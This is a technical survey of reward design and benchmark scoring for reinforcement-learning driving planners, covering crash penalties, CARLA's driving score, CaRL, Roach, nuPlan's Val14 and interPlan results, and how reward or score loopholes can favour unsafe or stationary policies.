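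A smaller group of rewards penalises near misses, often by applying a penalty when time to collision falls below a threshold. In some versions, the penalty grows as the time shrinks. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining such a term with a collision penalty that depends on severity. They also found that most of the rewards add up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules without giving safety priority when these conflict. The only method they found for validating a reward was a manual one by Knox and colleagues.

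Newer reward functions vary in how they penalize collisions. *REAP* (2026), on automated parking, still describes a fixed penalty for any collision as the standard approach, and proposes penalties for predicted collisions and for driving too close to obstacles. *How to Brake?* (2025), on emergency braking, combines a penalty proportional to the relative speed of the impact with one based on time to collision. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) assigns a fixed return of −5 to any 3.2-second stretch with a collision or a serious departure from the road, but also lowers the reward when the time to collision is short.

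The indifference calculation also works on newer rewards. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask (2026) gives each car 0.25 points for every waypoint it reaches and a collision penalty of $C(1 + 0.1v)$, where $C$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Even for the most cautious cars, with $C = 1$, the penalty for a crash at 15 m/s is 2.5 points, equal to the reward for ten waypoints. If standing still earns nothing, these cars score higher by driving as long as they reach more than ten waypoints per crash. The leniency here is partly deliberate, because Sisask varies the penalty to simulate different kinds of driver.

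### Rising returns and separate metrics

Because the reward trades crashes against time and progress, a policy's average return can rise while the policy becomes more dangerous. At the junction of Isele and colleagues, a policy that waits for a clear gap, needs 12 seconds and never crashes would earn 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 points per attempt. A policy that crosses in 4 seconds and crashes in 3% of attempts would earn 0.97 × 0.8 − 0.03 × 10.1 = 0.47. If training turned the first policy into the second, the return curve would rise, and a reader who saw only that curve would think the policy had improved.

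Defenders of these rewards can argue with good reason that the reward is only a training aid, and that researchers judge the result by collision rates and other separate metrics. The best version of the 2018 lorry policy completed every test without a crash, even though its reward scores a crash above staying parked. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that its policy learned to drive safely with the crash penalty set to zero, because other parts of the reward steered it away from danger and a crash cut off all further reward. A very large penalty can also prevent a policy from learning to drive, because the policy crashes often early in training and its best option is then to stand still.

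Knox and colleagues accept that last point but argue for a different remedy. Designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Knox and colleagues also point out a drawback of judging policies only by separate metrics. If a policy crashes often and the paper doesn't report its return, readers can't tell whether training failed or succeeded at maximising a bad reward, and those two problems need different solutions.

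Separate metrics also cover only the situations in the test. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a reward as evidence of what its designer wants. It warns that because designers write rewards with particular training situations in mind, maximising them elsewhere may lead to unwanted behaviour.

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, to write a reward function for a simple grid world. A simulated creature had to eat as often as possible but could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the reward functions led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did. Under some of the faulty ones, the highest-scoring policy was to stay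 at the water and never eat, because the designer had given points for not being thirsty. 97% of the participants had added shaping, which is extra reward meant to guide learning, although the algorithms could learn the task without it.

Tuning a reward by trial and error can also make comparisons between algorithms unfair. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a simple learning algorithm did with each, then ranked them again after changing only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. If a driving paper tunes its reward on its own method and then trains the baselines on the same reward, the baselines may therefore look worse than they are.

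Language models can now do this tuning. They write a reward, train a policy on it, look at the results and revise. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems on simulated robots, using benchmark scores that the language models did not write. On walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 policies reached at least 75% of the maximum score, but two of the paper's own researchers, acting as raters, judged the movement of all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. None of the tasks involved driving, but the results show that a score separate from the reward can have loopholes too. Some of the camera-based driving models discussed later have no separate score, because their developers use the benchmark score as the reward.

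## The CARLA simulator and its driving score

Several of the reward functions in the audit came from work in CARLA, a simulator that covers whole towns instead of a single manoeuvre. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as open-source software that runs on a video game engine. The simulator generates camera images for the tested car as it drives among buildings, pedestrians and other vehicles in changing weather. It also supplies the exact position of everything in the scene, so researchers can test a privileged planner as well as a camera-based system. A simple controller drives the other vehicles, which follow their lanes, obey traffic lights and try to avoid obstacles.

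### The 2017 tasks

The first benchmark had four tasks: driving straight, making one turn, crossing town on empty streets, and crossing town among cars and pedestrians. Planners trained in a town with 2.9 km of road and were tested both there and in a second town with 1.4 km. An attempt succeeded if the car reached its goal within the time the trip would take at 10 km/h. The car could ignore speed limits and traffic lights, and a collision did not end the attempt.

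Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared a rule-based planner that used camera perception, a policy that imitated 14 hours of human driving, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning on camera images for 10 million steps, or about 12 days of driving. The reinforcement learning policy did far worse than the other two. On the hardest task it reached the goal in 7% of attempts in the training town, compared with 83% for imitation and 77% for the rule-based planner. In a new town the figures were 2%, 38% and 24%. In the training town, the reinforcement learning policy hit another car every 0.58 km but a pedestrian only every 17.8 km, a difference Dosovitskiy and colleagues attributed to the large penalty for hitting pedestrians. They suggested that the policy did badly overall partly because the simulator was too slow for the extensive tuning that reinforcement learning usually needs.

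For CARLA's *release 0.8.2* (2018), the developers ran the tests three more times. They called the results very close to the originals, and success on the hardest task was again 7%. But success on the one-turn task fell from 34% to 24%, and the distance driven between collisions with pedestrians fell from 17.8 km to 5.4 km. The results differed partly because CARLA's runs are not exactly repeatable. In two runs on the same machine with the same random seeds, one pedestrian bumped into another after 20 seconds in only one of the runs, and everything after that differed.

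### Longer routes and public leaderboards

Later benchmarks added denser traffic, longer routes and scripted hazards, such as a car that runs a red light. The best known are the CARLA Leaderboards. Researchers submit their code, and the CARLA team's server tests it on secret routes. Entries may use cameras, lidar and radar, and one category also allows a detailed map. They may not use the true positions of objects in the simulator, so privileged planners need other benchmarks.

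Delavari and colleagues found that many reinforcement learning policies in CARLA can avoid collisions and stay in lane but cannot drive to a set destination because they have no route planner.

Leaderboard 2.0, the much harder second version, includes emergency vehicles, roadworks and opening car doors. Its public validation routes are about 10 km long, with roughly 90 hazards each. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), no entry scored more than 6.8 out of 100. When every system scores below 10, it is hard to tell from the scores which is better. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this problem in *Bench2Drive* by using short routes.

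### How the driving score works

The main metric is the *driving score*. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines it for each route $i$ as

$$\text{driving score}_i = R_i \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

where $R_i$ is the percentage of the route completed, $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $p_j$ is the penalty factor for that type. The final score is the average over all routes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* has the same formula with fewer types of infraction.

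A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle scores 100 × 0.60 = 60. A car that drives without a crash but stops for good at 60% of the route also scores 60. To see whether a planner crashes or gets stuck, readers need the route completion and collision counts, which CARLA reports separately.

The driving score also depends on route length. Suppose a planner hits one vehicle per kilometre and always finishes. It scores 60 on a 1 km route and 100 × 0.60¹⁰ = 0.6 on a 10 km route, although its collision rate is the same on both. A driving score therefore can't be converted into a crash rate, and scores from benchmarks with different route lengths aren't comparable.

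### The change of rules in 2025

The multiplying penalties had a side effect. Entrants discovered that they could score higher by ending the drive early than by finishing the route. In March 2025 CARLA's organisers therefore introduced Leaderboard 2.1, with the same routes and hazards but a new penalty. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives it as

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

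where $c_j$ is a coefficient for each type of infraction. The driving score is still route completion multiplied by the penalty.

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Score in 2.1 for a finished route with one such infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 58.8 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 62.5 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71.4 |
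| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71.4 |
| Taking over four minutes to pass a blocked scene | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71.4 |
| Driving much slower than traffic (maximum penalty) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71.4 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 80 |

The two versions give nearly the same score for a single infraction, but their scores diverge as infractions accumulate. Suppose a car on a 10 km route hits a vehicle at the end of each of the first nine kilometres. Under the old rules, it scores 1.0 if it finishes and 12 if it stops just before the second crash. Under the new rules, it scores 13.7 if it finishes and 11.8 if it stops, so finishing gives the higher score.

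The organisers advise against comparing scores from the two versions. *BLUE* (2026) still applies the old formula to longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes, each 1 to 2 km long, that has become a common test for planners in CARLA.

### Waiting at green lights

Roach is a privileged planner that researchers trained with PPO to act as a teacher for camera-based systems. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) introduced it. Its input is a map-like image of the scene from above, and its reward adds up separate terms for speed, position and heading. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PlanRL*, who built on Roach, write the speed term as

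$$1 - \frac{|v - v^*|}{6}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second and $v^*$ is a target speed from hand-written rules. At a red light the target is zero, so a stationary car earns the full point at every step.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, found that policies trained on Roach's reward sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Traffic lights in CARLA are red for much longer than they are green. If a light is red for 30 of every 40 seconds, a car that never moves earns the full speed reward three-quarters of the time and runs no risk of driving into anything. In many training runs, the policy eventually unlearned this behaviour. But Jaeger and colleagues show a fully trained policy slowing from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and speeding up again once past it, presumably because slowing down made it more likely that the light would turn red before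 it arrived.

Roach's reward also depends on a precomputed route that specifies which lane to drive in. Training episodes end if the car strays more than 3.5 m from that route, so the policy learns to change lanes at preset places regardless of traffic. Jaeger and colleagues often saw it collide with another vehicle at those places.

### CaRL's reward

CaRL, the planner that Jaeger and colleagues developed, replaces these separate terms with progress along the route:

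$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in one time step, so a whole route is worth at most 100 points. The soft penalties $p_t$, each between 0 and 1, reduce the points for progress:

| Behaviour | Soft penalty |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Straying from the lane centre | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking |
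| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Being on course for a collision within one second | 0.5, for the next 500 steps |
| Harsh braking, acceleration or turning | Between 1 and 0.5, depending on how many of six limits the car exceeds |

A serious infraction ends the episode, so the car can make no further progress. Serious infractions are collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 m from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. $T$ is an extra penalty of 1 point for a collision or running a red light, and zero otherwise.

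Under this reward, a car earns nothing for waiting at a green light. A car that finishes its route without an infraction earns both the highest return and the highest driving score. The reward fails one of the audit's checks, because a car that crashes halfway earns up to 50 − 1 = 49 points while a parked car earns none. Jaeger and colleagues kept $T$ small so that the policy would not learn to stand still.

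The discount factor of 0.99 makes the reward even more lenient. On a 1 km training route, a car doing 16 km/h earns about 0.044 points per step, at ten steps a second, and its discounted future reward is about 4.4 points. If it crashes immediately, it loses those 4.4 points plus 1 more. If it waits ten seconds for a gap, it loses 2.8 points, because rewards 100 steps away count for 37% of their value. The car therefore earns more on average by going at once unless the chance of a crash exceeds about 50%. If going also triggers the time-to-collision penalty, the threshold drops to about 18%. Either threshold would be absurd for a human driver. However, the other penalties also affect the trained policy, and it may drive much more carefully than these figures suggest.

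### Training on 300 million steps

Earlier researchers avoided such simple rewards because policies learned too little from them in traffic. Jaeger and colleagues found that which reward worked better depended on the size of the mini-batch, the number of recorded steps PPO uses for each update of the network. With 256 steps, the driving score was 34 with Roach's reward and 21 with the simple reward. With 1,024 steps, the scores were 2 and 38. In the large-batch runs with Roach's reward, the policy got stuck standing still on many routes, where it kept collecting points for position and heading.

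Larger batches let many simulators run in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues used 128 simulators to train CaRL on 300 million steps, almost a year of driving, in a week on one server with eight graphics processors. Their previous runs had used 10 million steps. Training on more data with larger batches raised the driving score from 31 to 64.

### Results on longest6 v2

Each route in longest6 v2 has 5 to 21 hazards of seven types. Jaeger and colleagues ran all the planners themselves under the Leaderboard 2.0 scoring rules. All the planners are privileged. They trained one of them, the imitation learning planner PlanT, to copy PDM-Lite.

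| Planner | Method | Driving score | Route completion | Vehicle collisions | Pedestrian collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Rules | 73 | 100% | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| PlanT | Imitation | 62 | 96% | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% | 2.42 | 0.45 |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% | 2.55 | 0.97 |

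CaRL scores far higher than the other two reinforcement learning planners. But it trained on 30 times as much data as Roach, so its 42-point lead over Roach does not measure the effect of the reward alone. Its two-point lead over PlanT is no bigger than the variation between CaRL's own training runs.

PDM-Lite, the rule-based planner, came first, but it used information that no perception system could supply. It reads from the benchmark which type of hazard is coming and how the designers set it up, then applies a rule written for that type. Jaeger and colleagues think PDM-Lite is better seen as a way to produce training data for imitation. It also drove more slowly than CaRL, averaging 12.5 km/h compared with 16.4 km/h, which may have helped it avoid collisions.

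CARLA normally reports collisions per kilometre. CaRL hit or was hit by another vehicle about once every 2.8 km. The audit's estimate for a drunk 16-year-old was one crash every 3,000 km, but that driver doesn't face a staged hazard every hundred metres or so, as CaRL did. The CaRL figure shows how well the planner handles frequent emergencies, and nobody has measured how often a real driver would crash on the same routes.

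### Who gets the blame, and what the score rewards

In one of CaRL's two most common failures, another car runs a red light at high speed, without reacting to anything, and hits CaRL from behind. CaRL tries to move out of the way but accelerates too slowly. CARLA counts this as CaRL's fault, as it does every rear-end collision. CaRL would look safer if the count included only crashes it caused. But the crash still matters to the people in the car, and a planner that reacted sooner might sometimes avoid it, so there is a case for reporting both the total and the number CaRL caused.

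CaRL's other common failure is taking a wrong turn, usually by missing a motorway exit. This harms nobody by itself, but it ends the route and can lower the score more than a collision does.

One design experiment shows how relying on the driving score alone can distort development. Jaeger and colleagues gave the policy a wider view, so it could see fast cars sooner, and showed it the route only at junctions, so it could choose its own lane. In training runs of 10 million steps, the rate of vehicle collisions fell from 1.41 to 0.91, but the driving score also fell, from 41 to 31, because the car took more wrong turns. A team that looked only at the driving score would have rejected the change. Jaeger and colleagues kept it, and more training recovered much of the lost route completion.

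The CaRL paper also lists what was not tested: motorway driving above 80 km/h, towns not used in training, most of the hazard types in Leaderboard 2.0, and real cars. CaRL did well on a second simulator, however, with a closed-loop score of about 91 out of 100 on nuPlan.

### Benchmarking errors

In *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving* (2024), published in the CARLA Garage code repository, Jaeger, Chitta and colleagues describe errors they consider widespread. The most basic is to compare scores from different benchmarks as if they came from the same one. Some research teams train in towns reserved for testing, leave out the scripted hazards or use the wrong traffic density. Others give an easier benchmark the name of a harder one, or claim the best result after comparing their system only with outdated systems.

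According to Jaeger and colleagues, Roach's conference paper claimed the best performance on the CARLA Leaderboard, but the tests used the Leaderboard's routes without its hazards. Roach's developers later corrected the claim.

Think2Drive is a harder case. It trains its policy inside a *world model*, a neural network that has learned to imitate the simulator and runs faster. Its developers reported a driving score of 56.8 on "official" test routes of Leaderboard 2.0, without specifying which. The secret routes are closed to privileged planners, and the public ones have about 90 hazards each. Think2Drive's reported success rate was 84% per hazard. If each failure multiplies the score by 0.65, a typical penalty, then each hazard multiplies the expected score by 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.65 = 0.944. After 90 hazards that leaves

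$$100 \times 0.944^{90} \approx 0.6$$

Jaeger and colleagues got the same result by simulating 10,000 routes, and concluded that the 56.8 probably came from modified routes. Their score of 7 for Think2Drive is also uncertain. Think2Drive's developers have not released the code, so Jaeger and colleagues had to rebuild it and guess several settings.

*Common Mistakes* also criticises papers that test only one random seed. When Jaeger and colleagues trained Roach with its original settings on five seeds, the average score was 22 with a standard deviation of 14. In the small-batch comparison, runs with Roach's reward averaged 34 with a standard deviation of 7, and runs with the simple reward averaged 21 with a standard deviation of 11. With only one seed each, the simple reward could have appeared better, since a run one standard deviation above its average would score 32, while a run one standard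 deviation below the average for Roach's reward would score 27. *Common Mistakes* recommends repeating every test at least three times, and sometimes doing several training runs as well. CaRL's main result is an average over three training runs, each tested three times.

A secret test server prevents some of these problems, but it can't check whether a paper accurately describes the system behind a score. *Common Mistakes* reports that the top three methods on Leaderboard 1.0 could not be reproduced. Their developers had released code and models, but these scored much lower than the published results. A later method that took first place had no public code. Jaeger, Chitta and colleagues think this lack of reproducibility is probably why progress on that leaderboard then stopped for two years.

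Many of the same people wrote *Common Mistakes*, developed CaRL and created longest6 v2, so an outside test of CaRL is useful. Lim and colleagues ran the released CaRL model on 76 routes from Leaderboard 1.0, using traffic settings from the Roach study. CaRL scored 58, Roach 75 and their own planner 80. This reverses the ranking of CaRL and Roach, but they warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because CaRL was trained with a different car model and a different version of CARLA. The result suggests that a policy can depend heavily on details of the simulator, which is a bad sign for moving it to a real car. In the same test, adding a simple emergency-braking rule raised Roach's score from 75 to 79, almost level with the new planner.

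### The case for simulation

In *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving*, Jaeger, Chitta and colleagues defend simulation against the objection that it is too unrealistic to guide research. They know of no evidence that CARLA or nuPlan has led researchers to wrong conclusions about which methods work, whereas open-loop scores on nuScenes clearly have. They also cite TransFuser, a camera and lidar system developed entirely in CARLA. TransFuser beat most of the 463 submissions in a 2024 competition on NAVSIM, a benchmark with real sensor recordings, and the winning entry extended TransFuser. In other areas of robotics, such as walking robots and drone racing, policies trained only in simulation already work on real machines.

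They concede that the TransFuser result is anecdotal, that NAVSIM is itself a kind of simulation, and that nobody has convincingly shown the same transfer for driving. In the TransFuser example, a design also did well on real sensor data, but no policy moved from CARLA to a road. CARLA's traffic is another weak point, because its road users still follow scripts and simple rules. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* calls realistic road users "of utmost importance" for urban simulators.

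## Tests built from recorded traffic: nuPlan and Waymo's driving logs

Some benchmarks start from recordings of real roads, so the road layout, the number of road users and their initial movements are all real, whereas CARLA's designers had to invent its traffic. The best known of these benchmarks is nuPlan, which contains about 1,300 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. *NuPlan* (2021) presented it as the first public benchmark to combine real-world data with closed-loop testing.

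### From a recording to a closed-loop test

nuPlan's simulator takes a 15-second stretch of a recording and loads the map and the position, heading and speed of every object the recording car detected. It puts the tested car where the human-driven car was. Ten times a second, the simulator then moves the scene forward. The planner, always a privileged one, returns a path for the next few seconds, a standard controller steers along the start of that path, and a simple vehicle model works out where the car ends up.

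The test has two versions. In the first, all other road users follow their recorded movements (log replay). In the second, which nuPlan calls reactive, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the other vehicles, while pedestrians still follow the recording.

Both versions become less realistic once the tested car leaves the human driver's path. Dauner and colleagues point out that if a planner drives faster than the human did, objects can suddenly appear in front of it. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that road users hidden from the recording car are missing from the simulation, so a planner can drive without a simulated collision through a space that was occupied in reality.

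Waymax, which researchers at the self-driving company Waymo released in 2023, does much the same with the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. These recordings last about 9 seconds, so the tests are shorter than nuPlan's. Waymax runs many scenes at once on graphics processors. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Waymax developers' figure of 319,000 agent-steps a second, where one agent-step moves one road user forward by one time step. Waymax provides separate measures, such as collisions and leaving the road, and researchers choose how to combine them, whereas nuPlan has an official overall score.

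### How nuPlan scores a scene

The closed-loop score for a scene is

$$100 \times C \cdot A \cdot D \cdot M \times \frac{5\,T + 5\,P + 4\,S + 2\,K}{16}$$

The first four terms are multipliers, and any of them can reduce the score to zero. The other four make up a weighted average.

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ | At-fault collisions | 0 after hitting a vehicle or person |
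| $A$ | Staying on the road | 0 if the car strays more than 0.3 m outside the drivable area |
| $D$ | Driving direction | Reduced beyond 2 m against the traffic flow, 0 beyond 6 m |
| $M$ | Making progress | 0 if the car covers less than 20% of the human driver's distance |
| $T$ | Time to collision | 1 if it stays above about 1 second, otherwise 0 |
| $P$ | Progress | Distance covered as a share of the human driver's |
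| $S$ | Speed limit | Falls with the amount and duration of speeding |
| $K$ | Comfort | 1 if acceleration, braking and turning stay within set limits, otherwise 0 |

Suppose a car covers 80% of the human driver's distance, keeps to the speed limit and drives smoothly, but once comes within 0.8 seconds of a collision. Its score is 100 × (0 + 4 + 4 + 2) / 16 = 62.5. If it had hung back enough to avoid the near-collision and covered only 60% of the distance, it would have scored 87.5. A car that drives at a quarter of the human's pace scores 77 if it does nothing else wrong. *Towards learning-based planning* acknowledges that the metrics reward conservative driving.

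The collision term leaves out collisions that other road users cause, as *LHPF* (2024) explains. CARLA, by contrast, counts every rear-end collision against the tested car.

A car that runs a red light without hitting anything loses no nuPlan points for it. In *DriveZero* (2026), engineers at the electric-car division of the Chinese company Xiaomi added a reward for obeying traffic lights. The rate of red-light violations, counted only where the human driver had obeyed the light, fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. But the policy's nuPlan score also fell in all six of their tests, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, so a team choosing by score alone would pick the policy that runs more red lights.

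### Results on Val14

The standard set of test scenes is Val14, which Dauner and colleagues put together in 2023. It has 1,118 scenes of 14 types, such as following another car or starting a left turn, with up to 100 of each. Jaeger and colleagues developed the reinforcement learning planner CaRL in CARLA, then retrained it on nuPlan and ran it on Val14 alongside several other planners.

| Planner | Method | Score, replayed traffic | Collision term | Score, reactive traffic | Collision term |
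|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | – | 93.5 | 98.8 | 80.3 | 85.6 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 98.1 | 92.1 | 97.9 |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 92.6 | 97.9 | 89.7 | 97.1 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 97.4 | 90.6 | 97.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.6 | 95.9 | 82.7 | 93.1 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.6 | 94.2 | 76.1 | 95.2 |

The collision term is the average of $C$ over all scenes, multiplied by 100, so 98.1 means at-fault collisions in roughly 2% of scenes.

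CaRL beats the planners that rely on imitation alone. Its score hardly changes when the other cars react, while Diffusion Planner and PlanTF lose 7 to 9 points. Jaeger and colleagues attribute this drop to imitation planners learning only from recorded traffic.

The ranking of the top planners is less certain. *DriveZero* and *Shift & Drift* both list CaRL's scores in the two kinds of traffic as 93.9 and 93.1, about 2.5 points higher than in the CaRL paper. Those scores would put CaRL ahead of PDM-Closed in both.

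Val14 contains only 4.7 hours of driving. In replayed traffic, PDM-Closed has about 21 at-fault collisions in that time, or one every 13 minutes. The simulator causes some of these collisions, which is one reason the rate doesn't estimate how often PDM-Closed would crash on a road. Even the recorded human drives lose 1.2 points on the collision term, although the human drivers presumably hit nothing.

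### Why the human drive does worse when others react

In reactive traffic, the human drive's score falls from 93.5 to 80.3. Its progress doesn't change, but the collision term drops from 98.8 to 85.6. This is because no human is driving during the test, and the simulator keeps the car on its recorded path even when other cars do things they didn't do in the recording.

Suppose the car is waiting 4 m behind a van at a traffic light. In the recording, both pulled away together at 1.5 m/s². Under IDM, the van might accelerate at only 1 m/s². After four seconds, the car, repeating its recorded motion, has covered 12 m and the van 8 m, so the car hits the van. A real driver would have pulled away more slowly.

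The drop shows that IDM traffic soon departs from what really happened. It does not measure how safely people drive. The car that scored 80.3 could not respond to the traffic around it, so its score is not a human standard in this version of the test.

The score in replayed traffic is a better reference, but it depends on how closely the simulated car follows the recorded path. Dauner and colleagues found that nuPlan's controller sometimes lets the car drift off that path. Canevaro and colleagues report a score of 96.4 for the human drives on Val14, about 3 points higher than the score Jaeger and colleagues report.

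### How PDM-Closed nearly solves Val14

PDM-Closed is the planner Dauner and colleagues built by extending IDM. A hybrid version, which drives in almost the same way, won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams. At each step, PDM-Closed does the following:

1. It finds the centre line of a lane that leads along the route.
2. It predicts that every other road user will keep its present speed and direction.
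3. It generates 15 candidate paths by running IDM at five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, on the centre line and 1 m to either side of it.
4. It simulates each candidate for four seconds and scores it with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own.
5. It follows the best candidate, or brakes hard if even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds.

PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, but it still scores 92 on Val14, compared with 77 for plain IDM, because the benchmark almost never requires a lane change. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) looked at every scene with a lane-change label in which PDM-Closed scored below 90. The human driver had changed lanes in these scenes, but the route never required it. In reactive traffic, the IDM cars also make the test easier. Distelzweig,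 Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, describe these cars as predictable, cooperative and uniform, and conclude that planners can do well on Val14 without anticipating what other cars will do or negotiating with them.

Hallgarten and colleagues also examined the 51 Val14 scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60:

| Cause of the low score | Scenes |
|---|---|
| The car starts too close to an obstacle or off the road | 13 |
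| An object suddenly appears in front of the car | 7 |
| An IDM car does something unsafe, such as running a red light | 8 |
| The planner makes a basic mistake, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |
| Collision with a pedestrian who follows the recording and cannot react | 6 |
| Collision while merging, because IDM cars ignore the neighbouring lane | 4 |

In 28 of the 51 scenes, the simulation is at fault, not the planner. In another ten, the other road user could not react as a person would. Small differences between the top planners on Val14 may therefore depend on how they handle such scenes, which matters little for real driving.

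### interPlan's altered scenes

To make the test harder, Hallgarten and colleagues built interPlan, a set of 80 nuPlan scenes with added obstacles, pedestrians or traffic, or with a new destination that requires lane changes. Some surrounding cars give way only once the tested car is fully in their lane. Under the stricter scoring, a car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero, and lane changes count towards the average.

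| Scene type (10 scenes each) | PDM-Closed | Plain IDM |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 18 | 0 |
| Accident site | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian stepping into the road | 48 | 66 |
| Squeezing past a parked vehicle | 74 | 0 |
| Overtaking a parked vehicle via the oncoming lane | 9 | 0 |
| Lane changes, light traffic | 62 | 61 |
| Lane changes, medium traffic | 62 | 61 |
| Lane changes, heavy traffic | 62 | 61 |
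| Average | 42 | 31 |

PDM-Closed's score falls from 92 to 42, which is still the highest of the eight existing planners in the study. It usually fails by stopping. At the accident sites, it waits indefinitely behind wrecked cars. Its score of 62 for lane changes overstates its performance, because it never reaches the lane it needs and gets those points for driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane.

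The learned planners did worse, with scores between 4 and 25. Hallgarten and colleagues got 53 by letting a language model choose the manoeuvre and PDM-Closed work out the path. Later work suggests that much of PDM-Closed's weakness comes from considering too few candidate paths. Wu and colleagues cite SPDM, a version that can consider more. With 15 candidates, it scores 42 on interPlan and 92.3 on Val14. With 60, it scores 63.7 and 91.6. The larger set seems better overall, since it gains about 22 points on the hard scenes and loses less than one on the easy ones, but Wu and colleagues present the difference as a drawback of rule-based planners, which they say need tuning for each benchmark.

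interPlan has its own limits. With 80 scenes, a single failure can cost more than a point. Distelzweig and colleagues also criticise it for covering few maps and for relying on IDM traffic.

### The 2026 record: TerraZero and DriveRL

Two reinforcement learning planners have since outscored PDM-Closed. TerraZero, from the simulation company Applied Intuition, learned entirely by self-play with PPO. Its developers took only the maps from nuPlan and filled them with random traffic, roadworks, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. It scores 94.2 on Val14 in reactive traffic, slightly above the 93.8 of Gigaflow, the self-play system covered in the next section. It scores 70.9 on interPlan and 71.3 on a larger set of 335 interPlan scenes.

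The interPlan result is a big improvement, but TerraZero was trained on the kinds of hazard that interPlan tests. That is a sensible way to train a planner, but it makes the score weak evidence of how TerraZero would handle hazards nobody thought to include. Wu and colleagues did not retrain the policy, but for each benchmark they adjusted the inputs that set its driving style. On the larger set, TerraZero's collision term is 95.5, which corresponds to at-fault collisions in about one scene in 22.

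DriveRL, the privileged planner in *DriveZero*, has the highest Val14 scores, with 95.2 in replayed traffic and 94.3 in reactive traffic. Xiaomi's engineers trained it with PPO on about 920,000 nuPlan scenes, half with replayed traffic and half with IDM traffic. Training ran for about 52 billion steps, roughly 100 times as many as CaRL's training on nuPlan, and took 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. A version that briefly simulates several actions before choosing one scores 95.5 and 94.5.

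*DriveZero* concludes that DriveRL has learned to drive better than the recorded humans. In reactive traffic, that comparison means little, for the reason given above. In replayed traffic, DriveRL beats the human drives by 1.6 points if they score 93.5, but loses by 1.2 if they score 96.4, the score *Shift & Drift* reports. DriveRL's collision term, 98.75, is practically the same as the human drives' 98.8, so the 1.6-point lead does not come from fewer collisions. DriveRL's training reward also had no penalty for running red lights.

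The Xiaomi engineers who developed the top-scoring planner also trained a version with self-play, in which the policy controlled up to ten of the surrounding vehicles as well. It averaged 93.1 over six nuPlan tests, compared with 93.0 for the standard version. They attribute the tiny difference to the benchmark's IDM traffic, which doesn't reward more natural interaction. Despite the nearly equal scores, they chose self-play for their real test cars because they expect it to prepare the policy better for human drivers.

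### New cities and imprecise controls

Val14's scenes come from the same four cities as the training data. To test planners elsewhere, Canevaro and colleagues made 1,182 nuPlan scenes from drone recordings of Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco. The drones filmed from above, so no road user is hidden behind another. Many of the scenes are crowded with pedestrians and cyclists. The team did not retrain the planners before testing them.

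They also had to relax the scoring. Under nuPlan's usual limits, the human drivers' score fell from about 90 to 65, mostly because of manoeuvres that were safe in reality. The new limits allow a car to stray up to 3 m outside the drivable area instead of 0.3 m, and to come within half a second of a collision instead of one second.

| | CaRL | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Replayed traffic** | | |
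| Score | 72.6 | 48.1 |
| Scenes without an at-fault collision | 89.3% | 89.3% |
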